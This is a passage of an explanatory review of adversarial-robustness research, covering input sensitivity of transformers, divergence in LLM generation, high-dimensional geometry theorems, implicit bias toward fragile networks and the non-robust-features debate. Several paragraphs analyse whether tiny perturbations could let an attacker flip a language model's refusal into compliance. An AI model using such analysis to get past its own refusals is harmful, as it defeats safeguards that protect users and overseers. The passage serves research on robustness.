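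As with images, low average sensitivity doesn't imply low worst-case sensitivity. The table shows three functions of 101 bits, including one that copies the first bit.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Chance that a random flip changes the output | Share of inputs where a well-chosen flip changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 101 | 100% | 100% |
| Majority | 8.0 | 8.0% | 15.8% |
| First bit | 1 | 1.0% | 100% |

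The first-bit function almost never reacts to random noise, but an attacker who knows which bit matters can change its output every time.

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a sequence one token at a time. They drew the weights at random and measured how often flipping one input bit changed the output, mostly on strings of 20 bits. For a typical random Boolean function, this happens about half the time. When they drew the weights from a wide range, it happened far less often for most transformers, and LSTMs were considerably more sensitive than transformers. With the usual starting weights, both kinds of network had low sensitivity, though transformers' average was still lower.

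Transformers remained less sensitive than LSTMs after training. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both networks on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels until they made no training errors. Many functions fit such data perfectly, and the transformers learned much less sensitive ones. Lower sensitivity can help a model learn. When the true label depended on only a few bits and 10% of the training labels were wrong, transformers still learned the correct function almost perfectly, while LSTMs memorised the errors.

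### Why sensitive functions are hard to learn

One explanation is that attention averages over many positions. Without layer normalisation, flipping one of n bits changes the output at the other positions by an amount that shrinks as 1/n. A transformer can still compute parity because layer normalisation divides a vector by the spread of its entries, which turns a tiny difference into a large one when the spread is very small.

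Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that this solution is fragile by bounding how much a transformer's output changes when all its weights move by a tiny random amount. For a function with outputs of +1 and −1, and for long enough inputs, the average squared change is at least as(f)/n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the model's vectors get larger. For parity, as(f)/n is 1. A model that returned 0 for every input would also have a squared error of 1, and its output would carry no information about parity. The weights that compute parity therefore sit at an isolated point, where a tiny change ruins the function, and gradient descent is unlikely to find such a point or stay there.

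The theorem doesn't imply that majority is hard to learn, because its average sensitivity grows only as √n, so as(f)/n goes to zero. But when the ones and zeros are almost balanced, flipping a single bit can still change the majority. Hahn and Rofin show that near such inputs, a transformer with fixed weights needs normalisation to amplify differences by a factor that grows at least as fast as the fourth root of n. A transformer can therefore be steady on most inputs but very sensitive on a few, which an attacker would look for.

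*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, by Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), examines how sensitivity varies from input to input. Kövér and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has many inputs of low sensitivity once the strings are long enough. Parity has no such inputs, because flipping any bit changes its value. The weights that compute parity at all lengths therefore occupy zero volume among all possible weights, and Kövér and colleagues conclude that transformers cannot learn it. In their experiments, the sensitivities of random transformers were heavily skewed towards zero, and remained so after training.

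The same theorem excludes the first-bit function, even though that function's average sensitivity is only 1. This is consistent with the finding that transformers learn functions of a few bits well, because the theorem applies to a single set of weights that must work at every length, and the experiments used short strings. The theorem guarantees that some inputs have low sensitivity but doesn't limit the sensitivity of the others.

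A preference for insensitive functions protects against random noise. If noise flips each bit independently with probability p, the output changes with probability at most p times the function's average sensitivity, as(f), a standard result that Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) use in *Trapped by Simplicity*. For the majority function on three bits with p = 1%, the output changes with probability at most 1.5%.

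But insensitivity is a fault when a small change to the input changes the correct answer. Peters and colleagues trained transformers on strings that contained random bit flips and then tested them on clean strings. The transformers learned the parity of a few bits, and the majority of a few bits when the number of bits was odd. They usually failed to learn randomly chosen functions of a few bits, even though they predicted the labels of noisy strings almost as well as possible. Because noise obscures small differences between strings, the function that best predicts labels from noisy strings is often less sensitive than the true one, and transformers tend to learn that function instead. A language model with this tendency might resist typing errors but also ignore a word such as "not" that reverses the meaning of a sentence.

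### How a small difference grows inside a language model

Physicists measure sensitivity by how fast two almost identical starting points move apart. If the initial difference is δ(0) and the difference after t steps is δ(t), the largest Lyapunov exponent λ is the growth rate in

‖δ(t)‖ ≈ ‖δ(0)‖·e^(λt).

With λ = 0.1, the difference doubles about every seven steps and is 22,000 times as large after 100 steps. A positive exponent and bounded motion are defining features of chaos. Because the motion is bounded, the difference eventually stops growing.

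In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked for such growth in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They added random changes of a fixed, very small size to the embedding vectors of a prompt. The model always picked the most probable next token, so any difference in the text had to come from these changes or from rounding in the computation.

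They first examined how each part of a layer affects a small change. The feed-forward networks could enlarge a change in the most sensitive direction at every layer, and they also enlarged changes in random directions on average, except in the first few layers. Attention could also enlarge a change at every layer. Normalisation counteracts this by removing the part of a change that only alters the vector's length and dividing the rest by the vector's size, so if earlier layers have enlarged a vector, changes to it are scaled back down. The connections that add each block's input to its output carry the original change forward, while normalisation keeps each block's input within bounds.

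In the whole model, a random change grew quickly over the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank in the last layers. Doubling the initial change almost exactly doubled the change in the middle layers, so the network behaved almost linearly for these tiny changes. Jaca and colleagues found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini-instruct, a model with 3.8 billion parameters.

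Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found that training Pythia, a family of open language models, made each layer stretch perturbations more, but the directions that consecutive layers stretched became less aligned. Overall stretching therefore doesn't have to increase when each layer stretches more, which is one reason bounds such as 10²⁶⁴ can be so loose. Farid also points out that a Lyapunov exponent describes long-run growth, but a transformer has only 6 to about 100 layers, so any exponent over layers has to be a finite-time version.

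In Jaca and colleagues' experiment, the distance between the original and perturbed runs' internal vectors grew differently over generated tokens than over layers. Typically, the two runs first produced identical tokens, and the distance could even shrink. Then the perturbation changed which token was most probable, so the runs continued different texts and the distance jumped. About 10% of the pairs followed other patterns. Because of the jumps, an exponential curve generally fitted the distances badly, so Jaca and colleagues also counted the tokens the runs produced before they first differed.

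These results are weak evidence of chaos in the strict sense, which requires arbitrarily small differences to grow smoothly and exponentially. Rounding may also have contributed to the results, because the perturbations measured 0.00025 to 0.0005 and the model's 16-bit arithmetic rounds typical internal values to steps of about 0.0005.

Both papers are preprints. Jaca and colleagues compared pairs of runs that started almost identically, while Farid tested how GPT-2 and Pythia escape from loops of repeated text at different levels of randomness in token choice. Farid cites Jaca and colleagues for the finding that nearby runs diverge and classes it as measured, so the papers don't conflict on that point. Whether the divergence is exponential is less certain.

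### How steady predictions can produce diverging text

A model can have low average sensitivity and still write a different text after a tiny change, because a long answer involves many separate choices. Suppose a small perturbation has a 0.1% chance of changing the selected token at each step. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one change is 63%. After the first change, the model's input contains a different word, which is a much larger difference than the original perturbation. The bit-string experiments measure a single yes-or-no output, so this accumulation cannot occur in them.

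The evidence doesn't show that transformers are unusually sensitive in the worst case, which is what matters most for attacks. On average, they are less sensitive than LSTMs. Standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant, unlike the layers of an ordinary ReLU network, but normalisation keeps its inputs away from the extremes that the proof of this relies on. None of these studies compares the worst-case sensitivity of a trained transformer with that of another kind of network on the same language task.

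Diverging text is also weak evidence that an attacker can control what a model writes. Jaca and colleagues applied random perturbations and counted any change in the text as divergence. They also chose perturbations small enough to keep the text on topic, so the two versions could differ in wording and still reach the same conclusion. An attacker usually needs a particular result, such as an answer to a request that the model would otherwise refuse.

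If a model generating a text reaches 20 points where two tokens are almost equally probable, about a million continuations are possible. If all are equally likely, a random perturbation has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular one. The text the attacker wants may not be among them, because a tiny perturbation can change only choices that were already close. If the model gives a refusal a probability of 99.9%, the choice is not close enough for such a perturbation to change.

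High sensitivity could help an attacker who can predict the effect of each change, but it makes that prediction harder over a long text because any error in the attacker's calculation also grows. Jaca and colleagues moved embedding vectors by tiny amounts, which someone typing a prompt cannot do. Chatbots do respond to changes in a prompt's wording and format, but those changes are larger and visible to readers. To test whether sensitivity gives an attacker control, researchers would have to choose the target output in advance and measure how often a search over real tokens finds an input that produces it.

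## Can a robust network exist, and does ordinary training find it?

A sensitive network could be replaced by a robust one if a robust one exists and training can find it. Several theorems rule out robust classifiers of any design under certain assumptions about how the data are spread out, but images probably violate those assumptions. Other theorems show that gradient descent can settle on a fragile network even when a robust one would fit the data equally well.

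### How rare errors can lie close to every input

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, and the network has to tell which sphere the point is on. The spheres have the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3. An attacker who moves a point along its own sphere cannot change the true label, so any error at the new position is a genuine adversarial example.

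After training on 50 million points, a ReLU network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet a gradient-based attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Errors this rare can still lie near almost every point because of concentration of measure, which means that in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any equator. On an ordinary globe, a polar cap covering 1% of the surface reaches down only to a latitude of about 78 degrees, so most places are far from it. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface begins 0.104 above the equator, so a typical point is about 0.1 away from the cap.

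A cap is also the arrangement that keeps errors farthest from everything else. Using this fact, an example of an isoperimetric inequality, Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(a)/√d.

Here *a* is the model's accuracy on that sphere, *d* is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(*a*) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point on a bell curve must be for a share *a* of the area to lie below it. At 99% accuracy, Φ⁻¹(*a*) is 2.33 and the distance is 0.104. Doubling the distance would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distances were close to this limit.

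The theorem doesn't apply to a model that makes no errors, and such models exist for this task. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a robust classifier from distances between points. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while a point on the outer sphere is farther than that from nearly every other point.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network that rotates the input to get coordinates z₁, …, z₅₀₀ and computes α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀². It labels the input "outer" if the sum exceeds 1, so it classifies every point correctly when all the coefficients α are between 0.59 and 1. The network learned such coefficients from unlimited training data, but when it was trained on a million points, most coefficients ended up outside this range. It still made no errors on 20 million random points. A random input spreads its length over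 all 500 axes, so the sum depends on the average coefficient, and coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. An attacker can instead choose a point on the inner sphere whose length is all on one axis. If that axis has a coefficient of 1.5, the sum is 1.5, and the network misclassifies the point as "outer".

They then started the same kind of network with perfect coefficients and trained it. The average loss fell, but the training objective moved the network away from a robust solution, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find adversarial examples again.

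### Do these theorems apply to images?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a result that covers any classifier, including one with no test errors. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For a random image from this class, either the classifier gets it wrong or an image with a different predicted label lies within an L2 distance of ε. The probability of this is at least

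1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

U is the class's highest density, on a scale where images spread evenly over all possible pixel values have a density of 1.

With ε = 10, the expression multiplying U is about 2 × 10⁻²⁷⁵, so the theorem gives a strong guarantee unless U is enormous, which it probably is for real images. Suppose that in every image of some class, the same 1,000 of the 150,528 values in a colour photograph fall in the upper half of their range. The class then fills at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the space of possible images, so U is at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything.

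The theorem is weaker still for the L∞ norm. At a budget of 8/255, the expression multiplying U is about 5, so the lower bound on the probability is negative even for a class spread evenly over the whole space. Shafahi and colleagues give a tighter version that can be informative when the classifier assigns a class only a small share of the space.

The theorem's definition of an adversarial example is also too broad. It requires the predicted label to change, but it doesn't require the true label to stay the same. In the theorem's version for spheres, suppose the true classes are the northern and southern halves of a high-dimensional sphere. Even for a perfect classifier, nearly every point is a short step from a point with a different predicted label. But that step crosses the equator, so the true label changes too, and the classifier is right at both points.

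Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that vulnerability comes mainly from the distribution of the data rather than the number of dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, similarly treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry, since real images may lie on a much more structured surface than a sphere.

The curvature penalty that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested made an image network much more robust, even though the network made more errors on unaltered images. The original network was therefore probably not close to the kind of limit seen with the spheres, where networks could become more robust only by making fewer errors.

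### Class separation and the cost in accuracy

If images from different classes never lie close together, an accurate and robust classifier must exist. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves this by constructing one. For two classes whose images are always at least 2r apart, its idea amounts to the function

f(x) = (distance from x to the nearest negative image − distance from x to the nearest positive image)/(2r).

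The function f is at least 1 on a positive image and at most −1 on a negative one. Moving x by a length s changes each distance by at most s, so f changes by at most s/r. Moving an image by less than r therefore can't flip the sign of f.

The paper also reports that classes in common image datasets are separated by more than the usual attack budgets require. This is good evidence that vulnerability isn't inherent in those tasks. But f uses the distance to every image in a class, including images that nobody has taken yet. A real program would have only its training images, and distance between pixel values is a poor guide to what a new photograph shows.

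Training image classifiers to resist attacks usually reduces their accuracy on unaltered images to some extent. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that this loss can be unavoidable. In a version of their example, the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature matches it 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features is drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time.

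An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can shift all the weak features by 0.06 towards the wrong label. Their average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists this attack, but its accuracy can't exceed 95%.

No classifier can avoid the conflict between accuracy on unaltered inputs and robust accuracy. When the strong feature is right, an attacked input labelled +1 looks exactly like an unaltered input labelled −1 whose strong feature is wrong. The strong feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, so robust accuracy is at most 19 times the error rate on unaltered inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

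This example depends on overlapping classes, since bell curves can produce the same input under either label. When classes are separated, f is both accurate and robust, so the trade-off doesn't always hold. If image classes are separated, the accuracy lost in practice must come from the training method, the type of network or a shortage of data.

Some theory supports a shortage of data as an explanation. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers tasks that some linear classifier can solve robustly, where the data aren't too spread out relative to the gap between classes. On these tasks, the number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but the number needed for robust accuracy can grow in proportion to it. So even when a robust classifier exists, learning it can take far more data than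 learning one that is only accurate on ordinary inputs.

### The law of robustness

Robustness may also require a larger network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p parameters that fits n training examples in d dimensions. The labels contain some random noise, and the model fits them more closely than it could by learning the true pattern alone. For inputs scaled to a length of about 1, they prove that the model's Lipschitz constant L satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

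L ≥ √(nd/p).

The proof also relies on concentration of measure. In high dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so the chance that a given one fits n noisy labels is about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For at least one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

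MNIST has n = 60,000 training images of d = 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. For a network with a million parameters, the law gives a Lipschitz constant of at least about √47, or 7. If each image is scaled to length 1, a function this steep could go from −1 to +1 over a distance of 2/7, or about 0.29. Lowering the bound to 1 would take about 47 million parameters.

These figures are rough, both because constants are missing and because the law's d should reflect how many directions the data really vary in. If digits vary in only about 20 directions, a network with a million parameters has a bound of about 1.1. The law also gives only the minimum size needed for robustness, so a network of that size may still not be robust.

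### What gradient training selects

Many different networks can fit the same training data, and a training method tends to pick one kind of solution among them. This tendency is called implicit bias. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that it can lead to a fragile network even when a robust one exists.

Their training set has m examples, each a vector xᵢ of length √d with a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. The examples are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is small compared with d, as it usually is for random vectors in high dimensions. The network has two layers:

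N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ·ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

The sign of N(x) is the predicted label.

A robust network is easy to construct. Each example gets its own ReLU unit, with the bias bⱼ set so that the unit stays off for all the other examples. Near any example, only that example's unit affects the output, and flipping the output's sign takes a change whose length is a fixed fraction of √d. No network can do much better, because examples with opposite labels are only about √(2d) apart.

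Vardi and colleagues study gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic or exponential loss. Both losses keep falling as the scores grow. Once the network classifies every example correctly, the weights grow without limit, and only their relative sizes settle down. Earlier theorems established that these relative sizes approach a point that meets the first-order conditions, known as the KKT conditions, for solving this problem:

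minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i,

where θ is the list of all the weights and biases. Roughly, training looks for the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 in the right direction.

For a linear classifier, small weights help robustness because they put the boundary as far as possible from the data. Vardi and colleagues show that this fails for two layers. Suppose there are d = 10,000 examples of length 100, one along each axis, and half have each label. The robust network uses wⱼ = 2xⱼ/d and a bias of −1 for every unit. An alternative network halves these weights and sets the biases to zero. Both give every example the required score of +1 or −1. But the squares of all the weights and biases total 20,004 in the robust network and 10,001 in the alternative, so minimising this sum favours the alternative.

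The alternative network is much easier to attack than the robust one. For any example, the units that belong to the other examples are exactly at their thresholds, so a tiny change can switch them on. An attacker can take a positive example and add 4/d times each of the 5,000 negative examples. This switches on 5,000 units, each of which lowers the score by 0.0004, so the score falls by 2, from 1 to −1. The change has a length of 2.8, while the robust network withstands any change shorter than 50. A random change of length 2.8 typically moves the alternative network's score by less than 0.02.

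The general theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width that meet the KKT conditions. If each label makes up at least a fixed share of the data, an attacker can fool the network on every training example with one vector z, proportional to y₁x₁ + … + yₘxₘ, by subtracting it from positive examples and adding it to negative ones. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/m). When the examples are almost exactly orthogonal and m grows in proportion to d, z stays about the same length while the change a robust network can withstand grows as √d. Since z depends only on the training data, the same z works on every network that gradient flow might reach from those data.

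The theorem applies to at most roughly d examples if they are orthogonal and √d if they are random. Experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond those limits. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points in up to 1,000 dimensions, with as many as d^1.5 examples, or about 32,000. A single small change still flipped the network's predictions for all the examples with scores near the minimum, at least 92% of the data. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. However, the training labels were random, and training continued until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, much further than ordinary training goes.

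### Networks that generalise and are still fragile

Random labels give a network no pattern to generalise from, so *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies data drawn from k clusters, where all the points in a cluster have the same label. The cluster centres are nearly orthogonal, and each is at a distance of √d from the origin.

A two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient flow on enough examples from each cluster classifies new points correctly with high probability, even if it has far more parameters than training examples. Yet one fixed change, of length at most a constant times √(d/k), flips its answer on almost all new points. Frei and colleagues also construct a network of the same type that withstands changes of length up to √d/8, so its advantage over the trained network grows as √k.

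Near any input, the robust network responds only to changes in the direction of that input's own cluster. The trained network responds to changes in the directions of all k clusters, so an attacker can move the input slightly in each direction and the effects add up, as many small pixel changes do in a linear classifier.

The training data contain enough information to avoid this fragility. If the clusters are tight, a program that copies the label of the nearest training example is both accurate and robust. The theorem holds at any width, so a network can be large enough to satisfy the law of robustness and still end up fragile.

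The theorem's conditions are hard to meet at realistic sizes. For images with d = 150,528, they allow about 300 clusters with exactly orthogonal centres if each cluster has a radius of about 1 and each centre is 388 from the origin. At the largest cluster radius the theorem allows for any d, images of this size have too few dimensions for it to apply.

### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal (2024) argue in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that a different activation function can make gradient training favour robust networks on the same kind of data. In their setup, the K cluster centres are orthogonal and scaled to length 1. In one version of their network, each unit outputs ReLU(w·x)³/‖w‖² instead of ReLU(w·x). For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary output times the squared cosine of the angle between x and w. At 60 degrees, the cubic unit gives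 a quarter of the ordinary output.

This affects what the units learn early in training, when their weights are small and change mainly in direction. Training pulls an ordinary ReLU unit equally towards all the clusters of its class that activate it, so the unit ends up pointing towards their average. It pulls a cubic unit most strongly towards the nearest cluster centre, so different units learn different clusters.

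For 100 clusters, the network that learns averages fails at an attack radius of about 1/√100 = 0.1. The one that learns separate clusters withstands changes of up to about 0.71, which is half the distance between two centres, so no classifier can do much better. To see why cubing helps, suppose 50 clusters have each label, and an attacker spreads a change of length 0.15 evenly over the 50 centres of the opposite class. The input moves by 0.021 towards each. In the ordinary network, these movements add up to 1.06, which outweighs the original score of 1. The cubic network cubes each movement before adding them, so the total is 50 × 0.021³, or about 0.0005.

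Min and Vidal proved that the two idealised classifiers have these properties, but only conjectured that training reaches those classifiers. They supported the conjecture with a partial proof and an experiment with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Min and Vidal as proving that gradient flow finds robust solutions on clustered data.

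Min and Vidal also trained two-layer networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. Networks with higher powers were more robust, and they were slightly more accurate on unaltered digits than an ordinary ReLU network. The fragility that Frei and colleagues found therefore depends on the activation function as well as on gradient training.

### How quickly training becomes robust

Gradient flow has unlimited time to reach its final solution, while real training stops after a finite time. Smorodinsky and colleagues measure the effect of this difference in a network with two ReLU units and one input, trained on two examples, at −1 and +1, with opposite labels. The most robust boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both examples. Gradient flow approaches this boundary in the limit, and so does ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size, once the network classifies both examples correctly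 with a low enough loss.

Gradient descent approaches the best boundary, at 0, extremely slowly. After t steps, the boundary's distance from 0 is a fraction whose numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights. The denominator, a difference between two weights, grows only as ln(t), so for almost all starting weights the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/ln(t). The numerator was at least 1 in about 10% of successful runs. With a numerator of 1, getting within 0.01 of the best boundary requires a denominator of 100, which would take something like 10⁴⁴ steps at the step size of 0.05 that Smorodinsky and colleagues used in their experiments.

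They call this prohibitively slow and expect larger networks to have the same problem. But the slowness mainly affects the last part of the improvement. With the same numerator, a million steps would put the boundary about 0.09 from the best position and still about 0.91 from the nearest example. That loss of robustness is small compared with the gap in the example with 10,000 axes, where a change of 2.8 fooled one network and the other withstood anything below 50. Slow convergence is therefore a weak explanation for adversarial examples very close to real images.

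### From two layers to transformers

Vardi and colleagues, Frei and colleagues, and Min and Vidal all prove their results for two-layer networks. The survey of related work in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) lists results on trained networks only for two layers, although theorems about networks with random weights cover deeper ones. Vardi and colleagues leave deeper ReLU networks as an open question.

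The proofs do not apply to transformers. The step from gradient flow to small weights requires a homogeneous network, in which multiplying all the weights by the same number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. For example, doubling every weight and bias in a two-layer ReLU network multiplies its output by four. Transformers are not homogeneous because they use softmax and normalisation. Frei and colleagues mention an extension of this step to a broader family of "quasi-homogeneous" networks, but their conclusion about fragility covers only two-layer ReLU networks.

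The proofs also require the training loss to approach zero, which a language model's loss can't do because the same words can have several continuations. If a phrase is followed by "mat" half the time and "sofa" the other half, the average loss on that word can't fall below ln 2, or about 0.69. Language models are also commonly trained with adaptive methods such as Adam, which Smorodinsky and colleagues warn may have a different implicit bias from gradient descent.

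The mechanism could still apply to transformers even if the theorems do not. If a language model decides whether to refuse a request by adding up evidence from many internal directions, small changes along all of them could add up to reverse the decision. None of these papers tests this on a language model. An attacker would also need to find text that produces those changes.

The argument from class separation is harder to extend to text because it requires a measure of distance that places inputs with different right answers far apart. Neither edit counts nor embeddings reliably do this. Without a limit on how far a jailbreak can be from a known example, a model would also have to respond correctly to every prompt an attacker might write.

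## Do the features a network learns explain its vulnerability?

Theorems about implicit bias show that gradient training can select a fragile network on artificial data, but they do not explain why networks trained on photographs are fragile. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that image classifiers learn patterns that predict the label but are too faint for people to see, and that attacks reverse these patterns. A newer explanation is that features may overlap inside the network because it stores more of them than it has dimensions.

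### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker changes each input, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this test.

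The earlier example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones contains both kinds. The strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, so its average is 0.90, and an attacker with a budget of 0.06 can lower that only to 0.84. The mean of the weak features, rescaled to a variance of 1, has an average of 0.95, which the same attacker can lower to −0.95. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favour the strong feature.

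Ilyas and colleagues trace the same conflict between accuracy and robustness to how much each coordinate varies. They analyse two classes of normally distributed points. If the coordinates vary independently, the best classifier weights each one by its class mean divided by its variance. Suppose the first coordinate has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The weights are then 1 and 40, and the classifier is 98.7% accurate, but the centre of each class is only 0.125 from the boundary. A classifier that used only the first coordinate would put the centres a distance of 1 from the boundary but would be 84% accurate.

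### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether real classifiers use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from CIFAR-10. For each image they picked a new label, ran a gradient-based attack to make a normally trained network return that label, and saved the altered image under it. The attack could move an image by at most 0.5 in L2 distance, equivalent to changing each of its 3,072 values by about 0.009. To a person, the result looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels, such as a clear picture of a dog labelled "cat".

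They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled images. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a version of a large photo collection with fewer classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
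| Altered images, new label determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, is the most informative result because every dog in that training set might be labeled "cat". A network that relied on what people see would learn to call dogs cats and get almost every test image wrong. The altered pixels must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class.

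The result for random labels is less clear-cut, as Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage*. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) use the example of a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes any link between this feature and the new labels, but an attack with a budget of 0.1 can push the feature 0.1 towards the new label, so a network can still learn a faint trace of a robust feature. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Goh found that such traces could produce a little accuracy. They can't explain the 43.7%, because when every dog is labelled "cat", the feature only moves from −1 to −0.9, and a network that learned from it would mistake real dogs for cats.

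Another objection was that the new network might just be copying the old one. Eric Wallace supported this by showing that networks trained on other kinds of wrongly labelled data also learned to classify correctly. Engstrom and colleagues replied that copying features is what they had proposed. A moderately accurate model might label a horse on grass "frog" because many frog pictures have green backgrounds, and a second model trained on its mistakes would learn that green suggests a frog. The second model can do well on real images only if the pattern it copied is useful for classifying them.

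Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set with mainly robust features. For each original image, they altered an unrelated image until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in nearly the same way. A new network trained on the altered images, without any attacks during training, was accurate on ordinary test images and considerably more robust than usual. When they used a normally trained network to make the alterations instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

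Ordinary training can thus produce a fragile network or a fairly robust one, depending on the data. Using data that produces robust networks as a defence still takes a lot of computation, because an adversarially trained network has to select the features first.

### Adversarial examples that carry no useful pattern

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found adversarial examples that the theory of non-robust features doesn't explain. His search lowers the sum of two losses:

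L(f, x, target label) + the average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true label).

The first term rewards altered images that fool the network f, and the second rewards those that ten other networks, trained separately on the same task, still classify correctly. Nakkiran then tested the altered images on a newly trained network and used them to repeat the relabelling experiment.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Accuracy on normal images after training on relabelled ones |
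|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

His examples fool the target network almost every time, but they don't fool other networks or teach them anything useful. In the L∞ experiment, the network trained on his relabelled images simply learned the wrong labels. It scored 75.9% when he shifted the test labels the same way.

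His version of the original experiment also gave weaker evidence for non-robust features than Ilyas and colleagues had reported. A network trained on ordinary L∞ attacks scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, so it had learned more from the visible content than from the alterations. Engstrom and colleagues report the opposite for their own dataset. The two experiments used different perturbation budgets, which may explain some of the disagreement.

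Nakkiran also built a task with no faint patterns to learn. Each image is all white or all black, with slight noise that keeps every pixel value near +1 or −1. The labels are wrong 10% of the time. A linear classifier can resist any L∞ change smaller than 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, before it memorised the wrong labels. The law of robustness describes the same effect, in which fitting noisy labels requires a steep function.

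Engstrom and colleagues accept these findings and say they never claimed that every adversarial example uses a useful feature. They argue that removing bugs from a network won't make it robust while useful non-robust features remain in the data. They also see support for this view in Nakkiran's table, where the examples that no longer transferred were the ones new networks could no longer learn from. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* had reported a similar link across five network designs. Those that learned most from relabelled images were also the easiest to fool with attacks made on the original network.

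Both sources of error therefore exist, and the search method affects which one an attack exploits. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes them and calls blind spots specific to one set of weights "adversarial bugs". Ordinary attacks probably rely heavily on patterns that networks share, because they so often transfer from one network to another, but these experiments can't show how much of the damage comes from each source.

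### Storing more features than dimensions

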